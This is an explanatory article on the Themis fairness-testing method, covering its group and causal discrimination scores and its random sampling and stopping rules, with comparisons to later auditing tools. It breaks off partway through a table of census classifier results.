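# Testing software for group discrimination with random inputs: the Themis method and its limits

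## What does the test measure?

Themis is a program that checks for discrimination in software that makes decisions about people. It runs the software on a large number of invented applicants and compares how often members of different groups get the decision they would want. Its main result is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, a number between 0 and 1.

Software now helps decide who gets a loan and how long a convicted person spends in prison, and its makers do not always know how it treats different groups. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood got the service. After politicians and residents protested, the company reversed its decision within days. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017),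 in *Fairness Testing*, use this case to argue that developers should test for discrimination before release, as they already do for other faults, and offer Themis as a way to do so.

### Decision software as a black box

The method treats decision software as a black box. The tester supplies an input and observes the decision, without needing the source code or knowing how the software reaches its answer. An input gives a value for each feature, chosen from that feature's fixed list of possible values. Galhotra and colleagues use an imaginary loan program whose features are the applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount. Race has two values, green and purple, and age has two, under 40 and over 40. The output is "give loan" or "do not give loan". In symbols, if K is the set of all possible inputs, the software is a function S: K → {true, false}, where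 "true" stands for the favourable outcome.

The tester must supply an input schema, which lists every feature and the values it may take, because Themis builds its invented applicants from it. Anything else that can influence the decision, such as a setting of the computer running the software, must also be listed as a feature. Before the test, the tester must divide numerical features such as income into brackets, and the choice of brackets can change the result.

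The definitions below assume a yes-or-no output, with one value plainly better for the person. If neither outcome is better, there is no discrimination to measure (Žliobaitė, 2015, *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*). For richer outputs, such as an ordered list of hotels, Galhotra and colleagues ask for a function, written by a domain expert, that rates the difference between two outputs from 0 to 1.

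### The group score

Take a single feature, say race, and sort all possible inputs by its value. Each value picks out a subgroup. The favourable-outcome rate of a subgroup is the fraction of its inputs for which the software returns the favourable outcome. If the feature has m values, and the rates of the m subgroups are p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, then

group score = max(p₁, …, pₘ) − min(p₁, …, pₘ).

In the 2017 paper's example, the loan program approves 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones, so its group score for race is 0.65 − 0.23 = 0.42. The score ranges from 0, when all subgroups have the same approval rate, to 1, when the software approves everyone in one subgroup and nobody in another.

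The same formula applies to several features at once, with each combination of values forming a subgroup. Race and age bracket together give four subgroups: green and under 40, green and over 40, purple and under 40, and purple and over 40. The number of subgroups is the product of the number of values each feature has, so adding an income feature with five brackets would raise it from four to twenty. Subgroups defined by two or more features are called intersectional.

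A second loan program shows how much the choice of features can matter. Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, wrote it to demonstrate version 2.0 of the tool, and its whole logic fits in a small table:

| Race | Income up to $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green or orange | deny | approve | approve |
| Any other | approve | deny | approve |

Themis found that this program approved 49.6% of applicants in the middle income bracket and 100% of those in the top one, so the group score for income is 0.504. As the table shows, the program approves only green and orange applicants in the middle bracket, and they evidently made up about half of the applicants Themis generated at random from the schema. When race and income are considered together, each combination is a single cell of the table, and the program approves either everyone or no one in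 a cell. Every approval rate is therefore 0 or 1, and the group score for the pair is 1.

The score depends only on the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates. With two subgroups this loses nothing, because there is only one difference to measure. With twenty, a program that approves 60% of applicants in nineteen subgroups and 20% in the last scores 0.4, and so does a program that approves 60% in ten and 20% in the other ten. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this and mention the standard deviation of the rates as an alternative, which would better reflect how far the software as a whole is from equal treatment. They chose the range, which captures the worst contrast between any two subgroups. The score is also never negative, so a tester has to look at the rates themselves to see which subgroup fared badly.

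### Where the score comes from

The group score extends an older measure for two groups. Calders and Verwer introduced it in 2010 in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, a paper on how to make a simple statistical classifier's output independent of a sensitive feature such as gender. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, called it the Calders-Verwer score and wrote it, for gender and income, as

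Pr[income high | male] − Pr[income high | female].

Their example uses United States census records. About 30% of the men in the data and 11% of the women belong to the high-income class, which gives a score of 0.19. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, the type of model that Calders and Verwer studied, to predict the income class. Its predictions had a score of about 0.34, so the classifier had widened the gap already in the data. Kamishima and colleagues explain that classifiers tend to discard infrequent patterns when they generalise, and women with high incomes were a small minority of the records.

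The formula's result is negative if women do better. Other researchers drop the sign. For example, *Fairness Constraints* (2015) gives the Calders-Verwer score as the absolute difference between the two percentages, which is the group score for a feature with two values.

Žliobaitė lists three ways to compare groups when a feature has more than two values. One can compare every pair of groups, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons for k groups, or each group with everybody else, or each group with one reference group. To reduce the results to a single number, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest, based on conversations with legal experts. The other option in the survey is a sum weighted by group size, but a small group that fares very badly would hardly affect the result. The group score is equivalent to comparing every pair and reporting the largest difference, because that difference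 is the highest rate minus the lowest. Themis extends this measure to subgroups defined by any set of features.

A group score of zero corresponds to a well-known definition of fairness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, a survey that shares its main title with the Themis paper, define statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, as the condition that the probability of a favourable outcome is the same in all groups:

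P(favourable | a) = P(favourable | a′) for any two values a and a′ of the sensitive features.

The group score is zero exactly when this condition holds. Otherwise, it measures how far the two most distant groups are from meeting it.

Equal opportunity, an alternative to statistical parity, compares only people who merited the favourable outcome, such as applicants whose credit really is good, and requires the software to give them that outcome equally often in every group. To check this, a tester needs the right answer for each input, but an invented applicant has no credit record against which to check the decision. Statistical parity needs only the decisions themselves, so Themis can generate and evaluate its tests without human help. However, the group score does not measure accuracy, so a bank that approves good and bad risks alike, at the same rate in every group, gets 0, the best possible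 score.

### The causal score and apparent discrimination

The group score compares applicants with each other. Galhotra and colleagues also define a causal score, which compares each applicant with altered copies of the same applicant. For a chosen set of features, it is the fraction of inputs k for which some input k′ differs from k only in those features and produces a different output, so that S(k) ≠ S(k′). A causal score of 0.13 for race would mean that, for 13% of possible applicants, changing only race can change the decision. The word "causal" is apt because the tester carries out an experiment by running the program again with only those features changed, which can't be done with a bank manager's decision.

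In the program with the table, changing an applicant's race can reverse the decision for everyone in the first two income brackets and for no one in the third. The three brackets are equally likely, so the causal score is two thirds, and Themis measured 66.9%. The gap between the races is still almost zero, because the two rows contain the same number of approvals. Angell and colleagues define the score slightly differently. They group applicants who are identical except in the chosen features into sets, and count the sets in which at least two members get different decisions. Both definitions give the same number because all the sets are the same size, and in any set with a disagreement, every member has a counterpart with the opposite decision.

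This second measure has had the more lasting influence. Chen and colleagues list causal fairness, the condition that no such pair of inputs exists, among the widely adopted definitions of fairness, and credit it to the 2017 paper. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) names Themis as the earlier approach closest to its own, but measures the most extreme causal effects instead of the average.

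Both scores, as defined so far, cover every input the schema allows, with each input counted once. Race is therefore statistically independent of income, savings and every other attribute. Software that doesn't use race must approve green and purple applicants at the same rate, so a group score for race clearly above zero (allowing for sampling error) is evidence that the software uses race itself.

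This inference fails on real people. Suppose that a loan program uses only income and savings, and that older customers tend to have more of both. The program will approve older customers more often without using their age. Galhotra and colleagues call either score apparent discrimination when the tester computes it on a chosen set of inputs, such as a bank's actual customers. The Amazon case and the census figures above are both examples. Kamishima and colleagues report that the gap between men and women was still 0.28 after gender was removed from the training data, because other features carried much of the same information. A restricted set of inputs can also hide discrimination if it doesn't include the applicants whom the software would treat unequally.

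### The tool and its versions

Themis comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Brun credits Meliou with the original idea of measuring bias in software, according to UMass Amherst's *Brun Receives IEEE 2021 TCSE Distinguished New Directions Award*, and Meliou traces it to her work on systematic problems in data quality. The 2017 paper came with an early prototype. In 2018 Angell, Brun, Meliou and colleagues presented version 2.0, an open-source Python application with a graphical interface. Themis is unrelated to themis-ml, which *Themis-ml* (Bantilan, 2017) describes as a library for measuring and reducing discrimination in machine-learning models. Development of Themis seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, shows no change to the code after August 2020 in a record last updated in 2025.

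A user of Themis 2.0 gives the tool the program's location and input schema, then chooses which features to examine and whether to measure the group score, the causal score or both. The user also sets an acceptable margin of error, the desired confidence that the estimate falls within that margin, and a discrimination threshold, which is the score at or above which Themis should report discrimination. Themis then generates random applicants and runs the program on them until the estimate is precise enough.

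Themis returns the score and the confidence in its margin of error. If the score exceeds the threshold, the user can examine the results that produced it. For the group score, Themis shows the favourable-outcome rates used to calculate the gap. For the causal score, it lists pairs of applicants, such as an orange man in the middle income bracket whose loan the program approves and an otherwise identical blue man whose loan it denies. A developer can trace both applicants through the code to find the line where the program first treats them differently.

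"Discrimination" is a technical term in this output, and the tool's makers do not consider every gap wrong. Galhotra and colleagues note that software for recognising pictures of cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. In the demonstration program, the gap between income brackets was 50.4 percentage points, far above the user's threshold of 20%, so Themis reported it. But Angell and colleagues comment that a bank may want to lend according to income, and they leave the user to decide which features to test.

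Žliobaitė is more cautious about measures of this type and advises against relying on a plain difference in rates alone for a dataset, because it treats all people as alike apart from their group. If natives and immigrants differ in education, for example, part of the difference in their acceptance rates may have a legitimate explanation, and only the remainder should count as discrimination. Random inputs remove this difficulty, since education and origin are unrelated among invented applicants, but they do not show whether the software should be using education or income at all.

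## How are the random inputs generated, and when does sampling stop?

The group score is defined over every input the schema allows, which is far too many to run for most programs. Thirteen features with five values each give 1.2 billion combinations. Themis therefore estimates each subgroup's favourable-outcome rate from a random sample. It stops sampling when the margin of error, calculated with a standard formula, falls below a limit the user chose.

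### The sampling loop

Suppose a tester wants the loan program's group score for race. The algorithm that Galhotra and colleagues give for this handles one subgroup at a time:

1. Fix the chosen features at the subgroup's values, for example race = green.
2. Draw a value for every other feature at random from the schema, with all of a feature's values equally likely.
3. Look up the finished input in a cache of earlier results. If it is there, use the stored decision. If not, run the program and store what it decides.
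4. Add one to the number of draws, r, and, if the decision was favourable, add one to the count of approvals. The estimated rate, p, is the approvals divided by r.
5. Once r has passed a minimum, calculate the margin of error for p. Stop if it is below the user's limit, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Themis then does the same for purple applicants and subtracts the lower rate from the higher. If the margin never gets small enough, Themis stops sampling after a maximum number of draws.

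The cache helps because Themis can use the same input more than once. An applicant it generates to measure the gap between races can also count towards the gap between income brackets, or towards the causal score. Reusing a decision is safe as long as the program always gives the same answer to the same input, which the 2017 paper assumes when it defines decision software as a function. A repeated input still counts as a new draw, so if the features left free in a subgroup allow only two different applicants, hundreds of draws need only two runs of the program. With a large schema, two random draws will almost never coincide, so the saving must come mainly from the causal test, which deliberately makes near-copies. Galhotra and colleagues say that caching significantly reduces running time, but their efficiency experiment measures a different optimisation.

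### The stopping rule

The margin of error in step 5 is

margin = z √(p(1 − p)/r).

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate from r draws and the true rate. The multiplier z depends on the confidence the user asks for: 1.96 for 95%, and 2.58 for 99%. Setting the margin equal to the user's limit e and solving for r gives the number of draws a subgroup needs:

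r = z² p(1 − p)/e².

In their efficiency experiment, Galhotra and colleagues used 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. At those settings, a subgroup with an approval rate of 50% needs 664 draws, and one with a rate of 5% needs about 127. The number of draws grows with p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, so subgroups in which nearly everyone gets the same decision need the fewest. For the loan program, which approves 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones, Themis would need about 471 draws for green applicants and 604 for purple ones, or 1,075 in all.

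The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so a program with a trillion possible inputs needs no more draws per subgroup than one with ten thousand. Halving the margin of error, however, quadruples the number of draws. The total also grows with the number of subgroups because each one needs its own sample, so twenty subgroups could take up to 13,280 draws.

Themis can also compute a score from inputs that the user supplies, such as real applications to a bank, but it then gives no confidence level. Galhotra and colleagues reason that the result can be only as reliable as the developers' belief that those inputs represent real use.

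### From two rates to one gap

The margin applies to each rate separately, but the score is the difference between two rates, so it may be off by twice the margin. If the true rate for green applicants is within 0.05 of 0.23 and the true rate for purple applicants is within 0.05 of 0.65, the true gap could be anything from 0.32 to 0.52.

*TESTSGD* (Zhang et al., 2022) gives an error margin for the gap itself. Its tool, TestSGD, looks for subgroups that a neural network treats differently from everyone else, and estimates the gap by sampling inside and outside the subgroup. If the estimated rate inside the subgroup is within ε₁ of the true rate with confidence δ₁, and the estimated rate outside it is within ε₂ with confidence δ₂, then the estimated gap is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the true gap with confidence of at least δ₁ × δ₂. The margins add because, at worst, one estimate is too high and the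 other too low. The confidences multiply because the two samples are independent and both estimates must fall within their margins.

TestSGD's worked example is a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicted a high income for 283 of 1,000 sampled white men aged 40 to 59 and for 91 of 1,000 other people, a gap of 0.192. At 95% confidence, the two rates have margins of error of 0.028 and 0.018, so the gap has a margin of 0.046 and a confidence of 0.95², or 90.25%. TestSGD stops sampling only when this combined margin is within the user's limit, here 0.05. If Themis did the same, each rate would need a margin of 0.025. A subgroup with an approval rate of one half would then take 2,654 draws instead of 664, and the confidence in the gap would be 98% instead of 99%.

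Adding the margins gives a wider margin than necessary for independent samples, because their errors often partly cancel. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard rule that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances. Under this rule, the margins in the example combine to √(0.028² + 0.018²), or 0.033, and the confidence stays at 95%. The gap between two Themis estimates with margins of 0.05 would have a margin of 0.071 at 99% confidence.

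It is not clear that this better figure applies to Themis 2.0, though. As Angell and colleagues describe its input generator, the tool first draws values for the features that are not under test and then goes through the values of the features that are. Every subgroup then contains copies of the same applicants, and the samples are no longer independent. This is a great advantage when the program ignores race. The green and purple copies always get the same decision, and the measured gap is exactly zero, with no sampling error at all. If the program reverses its decision whenever race changes, the errors in the two rates reinforce each other, and a gap between two rates near one half really does have a margin of 0.10. Adding the margins is therefore the safe choice when the tester does not know how the program behaves. (When there are more than two subgroups, picking out the highest and lowest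 of many estimates introduces a further error.)

### Subgroups in which almost everyone gets the same decision

The formula fails when all the decisions in a sample are the same. In that case p is 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) and the margin are both zero, however small the sample. Sampling then stops as soon as it passes the minimum sample size, and Themis treats the estimate as exact.

How much this matters depends on the minimum number of draws, which the published algorithm gives as a named constant without a value. If it were 30, a subgroup with a true approval rate of 5% would show no approvals 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Themis would then record a rate of zero, an error of 5 percentage points, which equals the margin the user asked for.

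If the true rate is 7%, there is an 11% chance that the first 30 draws contain no approvals, which gives an estimate of 0, clearly outside the margin. There is a further 5% chance that the first 30 draws contain one approval and no other follows by the 52nd draw. The calculated margin then drops below 0.05, and sampling stops at an estimate of 1.9%. The estimate therefore misses by more than the margin about one time in six, although the user asked for 99% confidence. These misses tend to widen the measured gap between groups, because they push estimates of low rates towards 0 and of high rates towards 1.

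Stopping early is right for Angell and colleagues' demonstration program, where more draws would be wasted because every combination of race and income bracket has a rate of exactly 0 or 1. But a tester who sees only 30 identical decisions cannot distinguish that program from one that approves a few applicants in every hundred.

One remedy is to use the Wilson interval, a textbook method from 1927. It contains every candidate rate q for which the observed p would be unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from q instead of p. After r draws without an approval, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(r + z²). With 30 draws at 99% confidence, that is 0 to 18%, which is a much more accurate description of what 30 denials can establish. Half the width of the interval falls below 0.05 only after 60 draws.

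Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses Wald tests for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. Wald tests rely on the same normal approximation as Themis's formula. Ferrara addresses audits of real data, where an intersectional subgroup may contain only a handful of people and the auditor cannot get more. Themis can generate as many members of a subgroup as needed, so the simplest fix is to raise the minimum number of draws. With a minimum of 100 draws, the chance of missing a true rate of 7% by more than 5 points falls below 1%. TestSGD's experiments used a minimum of 1,000.

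### Checking after every draw

The formula for the margin assumes that the tester fixes the number of draws in advance. Themis instead checks the margin after each new draw and stops as soon as it is small enough. Repeated checking weakens the guarantee, as Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) explain in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*. If each of two estimates has a 99% chance of being within its margin, the chance that both are may be as low as 98%. Each further check lowers the guaranteed level by another percentage point. The actual loss is smaller, because successive estimates share nearly all their draws, but the formula no longer guarantees the stated 99%.

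Statisticians call this practice peeking. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) measured its effect in simulated audits of models trained on credit and census data. The simulated auditor collects a batch of decisions, tests for a difference between groups, and collects another batch if the test finds none, without adjusting the test for the repetition. On fair models, this produced false alarms far more often than the rate the auditor had chosen, which ranged from 1% to 10%.

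Themis is less exposed to this problem than the auditor, because it stops when the margin of error is small rather than when the gap is large. Near an approval rate of one half, its rule is almost the same as a fixed sample size, since any estimate between 0.45 and 0.55 leads to a stop after 657 to 664 draws. The rule does most of its harm when the rate is near 0 or 1. Near 0, for example, sampling stops early if the sample happens to contain too few approvals, but continues if it contains too many, which allows later draws to correct the estimate. A tester who stopped once the gap passed the discrimination threshold would have the same problem as Chugg and colleagues' auditor.

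A bound that holds at every sample size at once removes the problem. Bastani and colleagues use one of these, an adaptive concentration inequality, in a tool called VeriFair. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

ε(δ, n) = √( [ (3/5) log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) log(24/δ) ] / n )

of the true rate, where n is the number of draws at which sampling happened to stop. The second term in the brackets sets the confidence. The first is the price of being allowed to stop at any time, and it grows extremely slowly. The table shows what the guarantee costs at 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. Its middle row is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that makes no use of the normal approximation but still requires a fixed sample size.

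| Method | Draws at a 50% approval rate | Draws at a 5% approval rate | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis's formula | 664 | 127 | approximately, for a fixed number of draws |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 1,060 | 1,060 | always, for a fixed number of draws |
| VeriFair's bound | about 2,800 | about 2,800 | always, whenever sampling stops |

A full guarantee thus takes about four times as many draws as Themis uses in the worst case, and about 22 times as many for a subgroup with a rate of 5%. For a program that runs in a millisecond, 2,800 draws take less than three seconds, so there is little reason to accept the weaker guarantee. The choice is harder if each run costs money or takes a minute.

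Chugg and colleagues' own solution is more efficient when the only question is whether a gap exists. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on pairs of decisions, one from each group. Each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁), where Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. The gambler uses earlier results to choose the stake λ, between −½ and ½, before seeing each pair. If the two groups have the same approval rate, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and report a gap with 99% confidence when the wealth reaches 100.

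In the loan program example, with a stake of ½ on purple applicants, the wealth grows by 50% in the half of all pairs where the program approves the purple applicant and denies the green one. It halves in the 8% of pairs where the reverse happens, and stays the same in the rest. At those rates the wealth would typically reach 100 after about 31 pairs, or 62 draws, compared with the 1,075 that Themis needs to estimate both rates. The actual method would take somewhat longer, because the stake starts at zero and its direction has to be set from the results. The method provides evidence that the rates differ, but not a precise estimate of how much.

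### Sampling until the answer is clear

Themis's users generally want to know whether the score exceeds their discrimination threshold, but the stopping rule doesn't use that threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the true gap is 0.42, a rough estimate is enough, and most of the 1,075 draws are unnecessary. If the true gap is 0.21, Themis stops at the same precision, which is far too low to show whether the gap exceeds the threshold.

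VeriFair draws samples until the whole interval around its estimate lies on one side of the threshold. The threshold applies to the ratio of two approval rates, not their difference, and the user supplies a model of the population to sample from. Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on 39 small decision programs to test whether the minority's approval rate was at least 85% of the majority's, allowing an error probability of one in ten billion. It reached a decision on every program in less than 200 seconds, using about 4,800 to 524,000 usable samples. FairSquare, an earlier tool that calculates the rates by a form of numerical integration, failed to finish four of the programs within 15 minutes.

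The running time rises steeply as the true value approaches the threshold. Bastani and colleagues showed this by testing whether a neural network recognised sketches of dogs about as well when they came from outside the United States as when they were American. The true shortfall was about 41%. When they allowed a shortfall of 15%, VeriFair needed 14,000 samples and about five minutes to reach an answer with an error probability of one in 100,000. When they allowed 40%, it took 84 hours, and at 41% they gave up after 96 hours. If the true value lies exactly on the threshold, VeriFair never stops, because no amount of sampling can show which side it is on.

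A tester can estimate these costs beforehand. Singh and colleagues give formulas for the sample size that an audit needs in order to have adequate power, meaning a high probability of detecting a gap that really exists. For two groups, the total is

n = ( (z₁ + z₂)(σ₁ + σ₂)/(τ − t) )².

Here τ is the gap the tester expects and t is the largest gap the tester would tolerate. Each σ is √(p(1 − p)) for one group. The constants are z₁ = 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, which limits false alarms, and z₂ = 0.84 for a power of 80%. The formula assumes the tester divides the draws between the groups in proportion to σ, so the group with the more variable decisions gets more draws.

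In Singh and colleagues' example, a model predicts high incomes for 35% of Black and 44% of white Americans in survey data. Detecting that difference takes a sample of about 855 people. Comparing how often the model correctly identifies high earners in each group takes 1,379, about 1.6 times as many.

The formula shows that a fixed margin can require many unnecessary draws for the loan program. About 131 draws would be enough to show that the program's gap of 0.42 exceeds a threshold of 0.2, and about 400 would be enough even with a significance level of 1% and a power of 99%. But if the true gap were 0.25 and both rates were near one half, the audit would need about 3,140 draws at the original settings. For a gap of 0.21, it would need more than 78,000.

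The weakness of planning is that the tester must guess the gap before the test. Singh and colleagues suggest basing this guess on older audits or a small pilot study. They leave open how to plan for large numbers of intersectional subgroups.

Sequential tests need no such guess, since they continue until the evidence is sufficient, but they still have difficulty near the threshold. After each query, the audit in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares how well the data fit a gap below the tolerance and a gap above it. It reports compliance or violation once one explanation is sufficiently ahead, and gives no verdict if the query budget runs out first. Models whose gaps were close to the tolerance often produced no verdict within a realistic budget. Access to the model's numerical scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions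 sometimes saved many queries, but it helped little in these close cases. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also say that their stopping limits are working thresholds with no exact guarantee on the error rate, so the method is weaker in that respect than VeriFair or the betting test.

"Undecided" seems to me-too-rarely used as a possible result in this kind of testing.

### Choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random

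All of these methods draw their inputs at random and differ only in when they stop. An auditor who pays for every query may do better by choosing the inputs instead. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, BAFA, for auditing language models that score texts.

BAFA starts with a small sample of texts and the scores that the audited model gives them. It then trains two small language models to match those scores within a tolerance, one making the gap between groups as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. The difference between the two gaps shows how much uncertainty remains. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the two small models' scores differ most, adds the new scores to the sample, and retrains both models. It stops when half the difference between the two gaps is within the auditor's margin.

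Hartmann and colleagues compared it with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group. Their measure of error was the average over 20 repetitions, and they counted the queries needed to bring it below a target:

| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
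| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, comes from a detector that Hartmann and colleagues had trained to be biased. On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the strict target and small at the loose one, and BAFA had larger errors than random sampling for the first 100 queries or so.

These figures do not apply directly to the group score, because BAFA measured differences in how reliably the model scores a toxic comment above a harmless one for comments about one group and about another. That requires the right answer for each text, which Themis does not need. BAFA also lacks the simple statistical guarantee of random sampling. Its interval depends on how well the small models can imitate the large one, and Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a working approximation when the small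 and large models differ in design. Repeated training takes considerable computing time, so BAFA makes sense when queries are expensive and computing time is readily available. For a loan program on the tester's own machine, a few thousand more random draws would take less time.

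## Can software with no group gap still discriminate?

Software with no group gap can still discriminate if race helps some applicants and hurts others in equal measure. The demonstration loan program from Angell and colleagues works this way, so its causal score for race is two thirds even though its group score is close to zero.

### How opposite biases cancel

We assume that the program's schema has four races (green, orange, blue and purple) and that the three income brackets are equally common. These assumptions fit the approval rates that Themis measured.

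Suppose a program evaluates 1,200 applicants, with 100 in each combination of race and income bracket. It approves the 200 green applicants in the middle and top brackets and the 200 blue applicants in the bottom and top brackets. It treats orange applicants like green ones and purple applicants like blue ones. Every race therefore has an approval rate of two thirds (200 of 300), and the group score for race is 0.

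The program denies 400 people, half of them green and orange applicants in the bottom bracket and half blue and purple applicants in the middle one. All 400 would have got the loan if they had belonged to some other race. Another 400 people got a loan that they would have been denied as members of some other race. Race makes no difference to the remaining 400, who are in the top bracket. The causal score is therefore 800 out of 1,200, or two thirds. A bank using this program could publish identical approval rates for every race and still have denied 400 people because of their race.

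Testing race and income together does produce a high group score, as in the first example of this program. But the tester has to think of adding income, and the result is hard to interpret because a program that ignored race and approved everyone with an income above $50,000 would also score 1 for the pair.

Galhotra and colleagues give another example, in which the bank uses a different rule for each race. It lends to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants, so the group score is again 0. To calculate the causal score, suppose the "random" choice depends on something irrelevant in the application, such as the spelling of the name, so that the program always gives the same answer to the same input. Then 21% of applicants (30% × 70%) have enough savings to get a loan if they are green but would not be picked if they were purple. Another 21%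 (70% × 30%) have too little in savings and would get a loan only if they were purple, so the causal score is 0.42.

### The causal test step by step

Galhotra and colleagues give the following algorithm for measuring the causal score, shown here for race:

1. Draw a random value for every feature, including race. Run the program on this applicant, or look up the decision if it is already in the cache.
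2. Make a copy of the applicant with a different race and everything else unchanged, and get the program's decision in the same way.
3. If the two decisions differ, count the applicant as a case of discrimination and go to step 4. If they agree, repeat step 2 with the next race until none are left.
4. Divide the number of cases by the number of applicants drawn so far, and apply the stopping rule from the group test to this fraction. If the rule does not yet allow a stop, go back to step 1.

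If the user chooses several features, the copies cover every other combination of their values. For example, with four races and two age brackets, each applicant has seven copies.

The margin of error applies directly to the causal score, because the score is a single proportion rather than a difference between two. The causal test can also take fewer runs. Estimating a causal score of two thirds at 99% confidence with a margin of 0.05 takes about 590 applicants. If Themis tries the other races in random order, it runs the loan program about 2.9 times per applicant, or 1,700 times in all before any savings from the cache. The group test needs 590 draws for each of the four races, or 2,360 in all. The causal test takes the most runs per applicant when the program is fair, because Themis then has to try every copy.

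Like the group test, the causal test can stop too early when the first results are all the same. With a minimum of 30 applicants, a program whose true causal score is 3% would score zero in 40% of runs.

Some of the copies describe people who could not exist. The census data that Galhotra and colleagues used includes a feature for each person's relationship to others in the household, such as "husband". When Themis changes only gender, it can produce a female husband. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also changes dependent features like this one, so that "husband" becomes "wife".

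Whether a program counts as discriminating can depend on whether the test changes only the protected attribute or also the features that attribute affects. In an example from Akash and colleagues, a hiring program uses only the rank of the applicant's college and years of experience. In the simulated population, belonging to certain ethnic groups worsens the college rank by five places. Themis would find a causal score of 0 for ethnicity, because the program never uses it. When Akash and colleagues changed the college rank along with ethnicity, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants, or 7.5%. Their test requires knowledge of how the features affect one another, which an input schema does not contain.

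### Why the group score cannot exceed the causal score

The causal score can be far above the group score, but the group score cannot exceed the causal score when the chosen features are independent of the others. To prove this, we split each input into a, the values of the chosen features (such as race), and u, the values of all the other features. Let S(a, u) be 1 if the program approves the applicant and 0 if it does not.

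Because the features are independent, the mix of u is the same in every subgroup. The approval rate of subgroup a is therefore the average of S(a, u) over one common set of values of u. If a is the subgroup with the highest rate and b the one with the lowest, then

group score = average over u of [S(a, u) − S(b, u)].

The expression in brackets is 1 if the program approves the applicant as a member of a but not of b. It is −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if the two decisions agree. Let F be the fraction of values of u for which it is 1, and R the fraction for which it is −1. Then

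group score = F − R.

Whenever the bracket is 1 or −1, two copies of the same applicant get different decisions. Every copy of that applicant then has a counterpart with the opposite decision, so all of them count towards the causal score. The causal score is therefore at least F + R, which gives

group score = F − R ≤ F + R ≤ causal score.

The proof compares the same values of u in both subgroups, so it does not apply to real populations in which race and income are correlated.

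Galhotra and colleagues' proof is less rigorous. They argue that a group score of θ means that a fraction θ of all inputs change from approval to denial when the chosen features change. But consider a program that approves all green applicants and no purple ones. Its group score is 1, yet only the green half of the inputs change from approval to denial. The other half change from denial to approval, and the proof has to count them too. Angell and colleagues also slightly overstate the result when they write that causal discrimination always exceeds group discrimination, since the two can be equal.

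For a feature with only two values, the causal score is exactly F + R. A tester who has both scores can then work out how many applicants the feature affects in each direction:

F = (causal score + group score)/2 and R = (causal score − group score)/2.

The group score equals the causal score if the feature always works in the same direction, because no opposite effects cancel out. In some types of model, the feature always does. A standard logistic regression adds up a contribution from each feature and predicts the favourable outcome if the total passes a cut-off. If being green contributes more than being purple, changing an applicant from purple to green can never turn an approval into a rejection. The same holds for naive Bayes, which multiplies a factor for each feature. A decision tree can use race differently in different branches, as the loan program does, and the group score can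 miss discrimination only in models with this kind of flexibility.

### Measurements on 20 classifiers

Galhotra and colleagues measured both scores on 20 trained classifiers, based on eight systems. Researchers had designed four of the systems to avoid discrimination:

- a logistic regression with a fairness constraint in its training
- a decision tree that takes the sensitive feature into account when it chooses its splits, called the fair-split tree here
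- a naive Bayes classifier trained on altered data, in which some records have a changed outcome or a different weight
- a decision tree trained on altered data, with some records removed, repeated or given a changed outcome.

The other four were standard classifiers from machine-learning libraries, with no protection against discrimination.

Galhotra and colleagues used two public datasets. The census data describes about 45,000 people, and the classifiers used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The German credit data describes 1,000 people, and the classifiers used 20 features to predict whether a person's credit was good or bad. The researchers drew a training sample from each dataset with equal numbers of both outcomes. The census sample had 15,500 people and the credit sample had 600. They trained each of the four fairness systems three times, to protect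 gender in the census data, race in the census data, and gender in the credit data, which has no information on race. This gave 12 classifiers that were meant to be fair. They also trained each standard classifier once on each dataset, which gave the other eight.

The table shows the census results in per cent. A dagger marks a group score that is higher than the causal score.

| Classifier | Race, group | Race, causal | Gender, group | Gender, causal |
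|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained logistic regression, protecting gender | 2.10 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Constrained logistic regression, protecting race | 2.10† | 1.13 | 8.90† | 7.20 |
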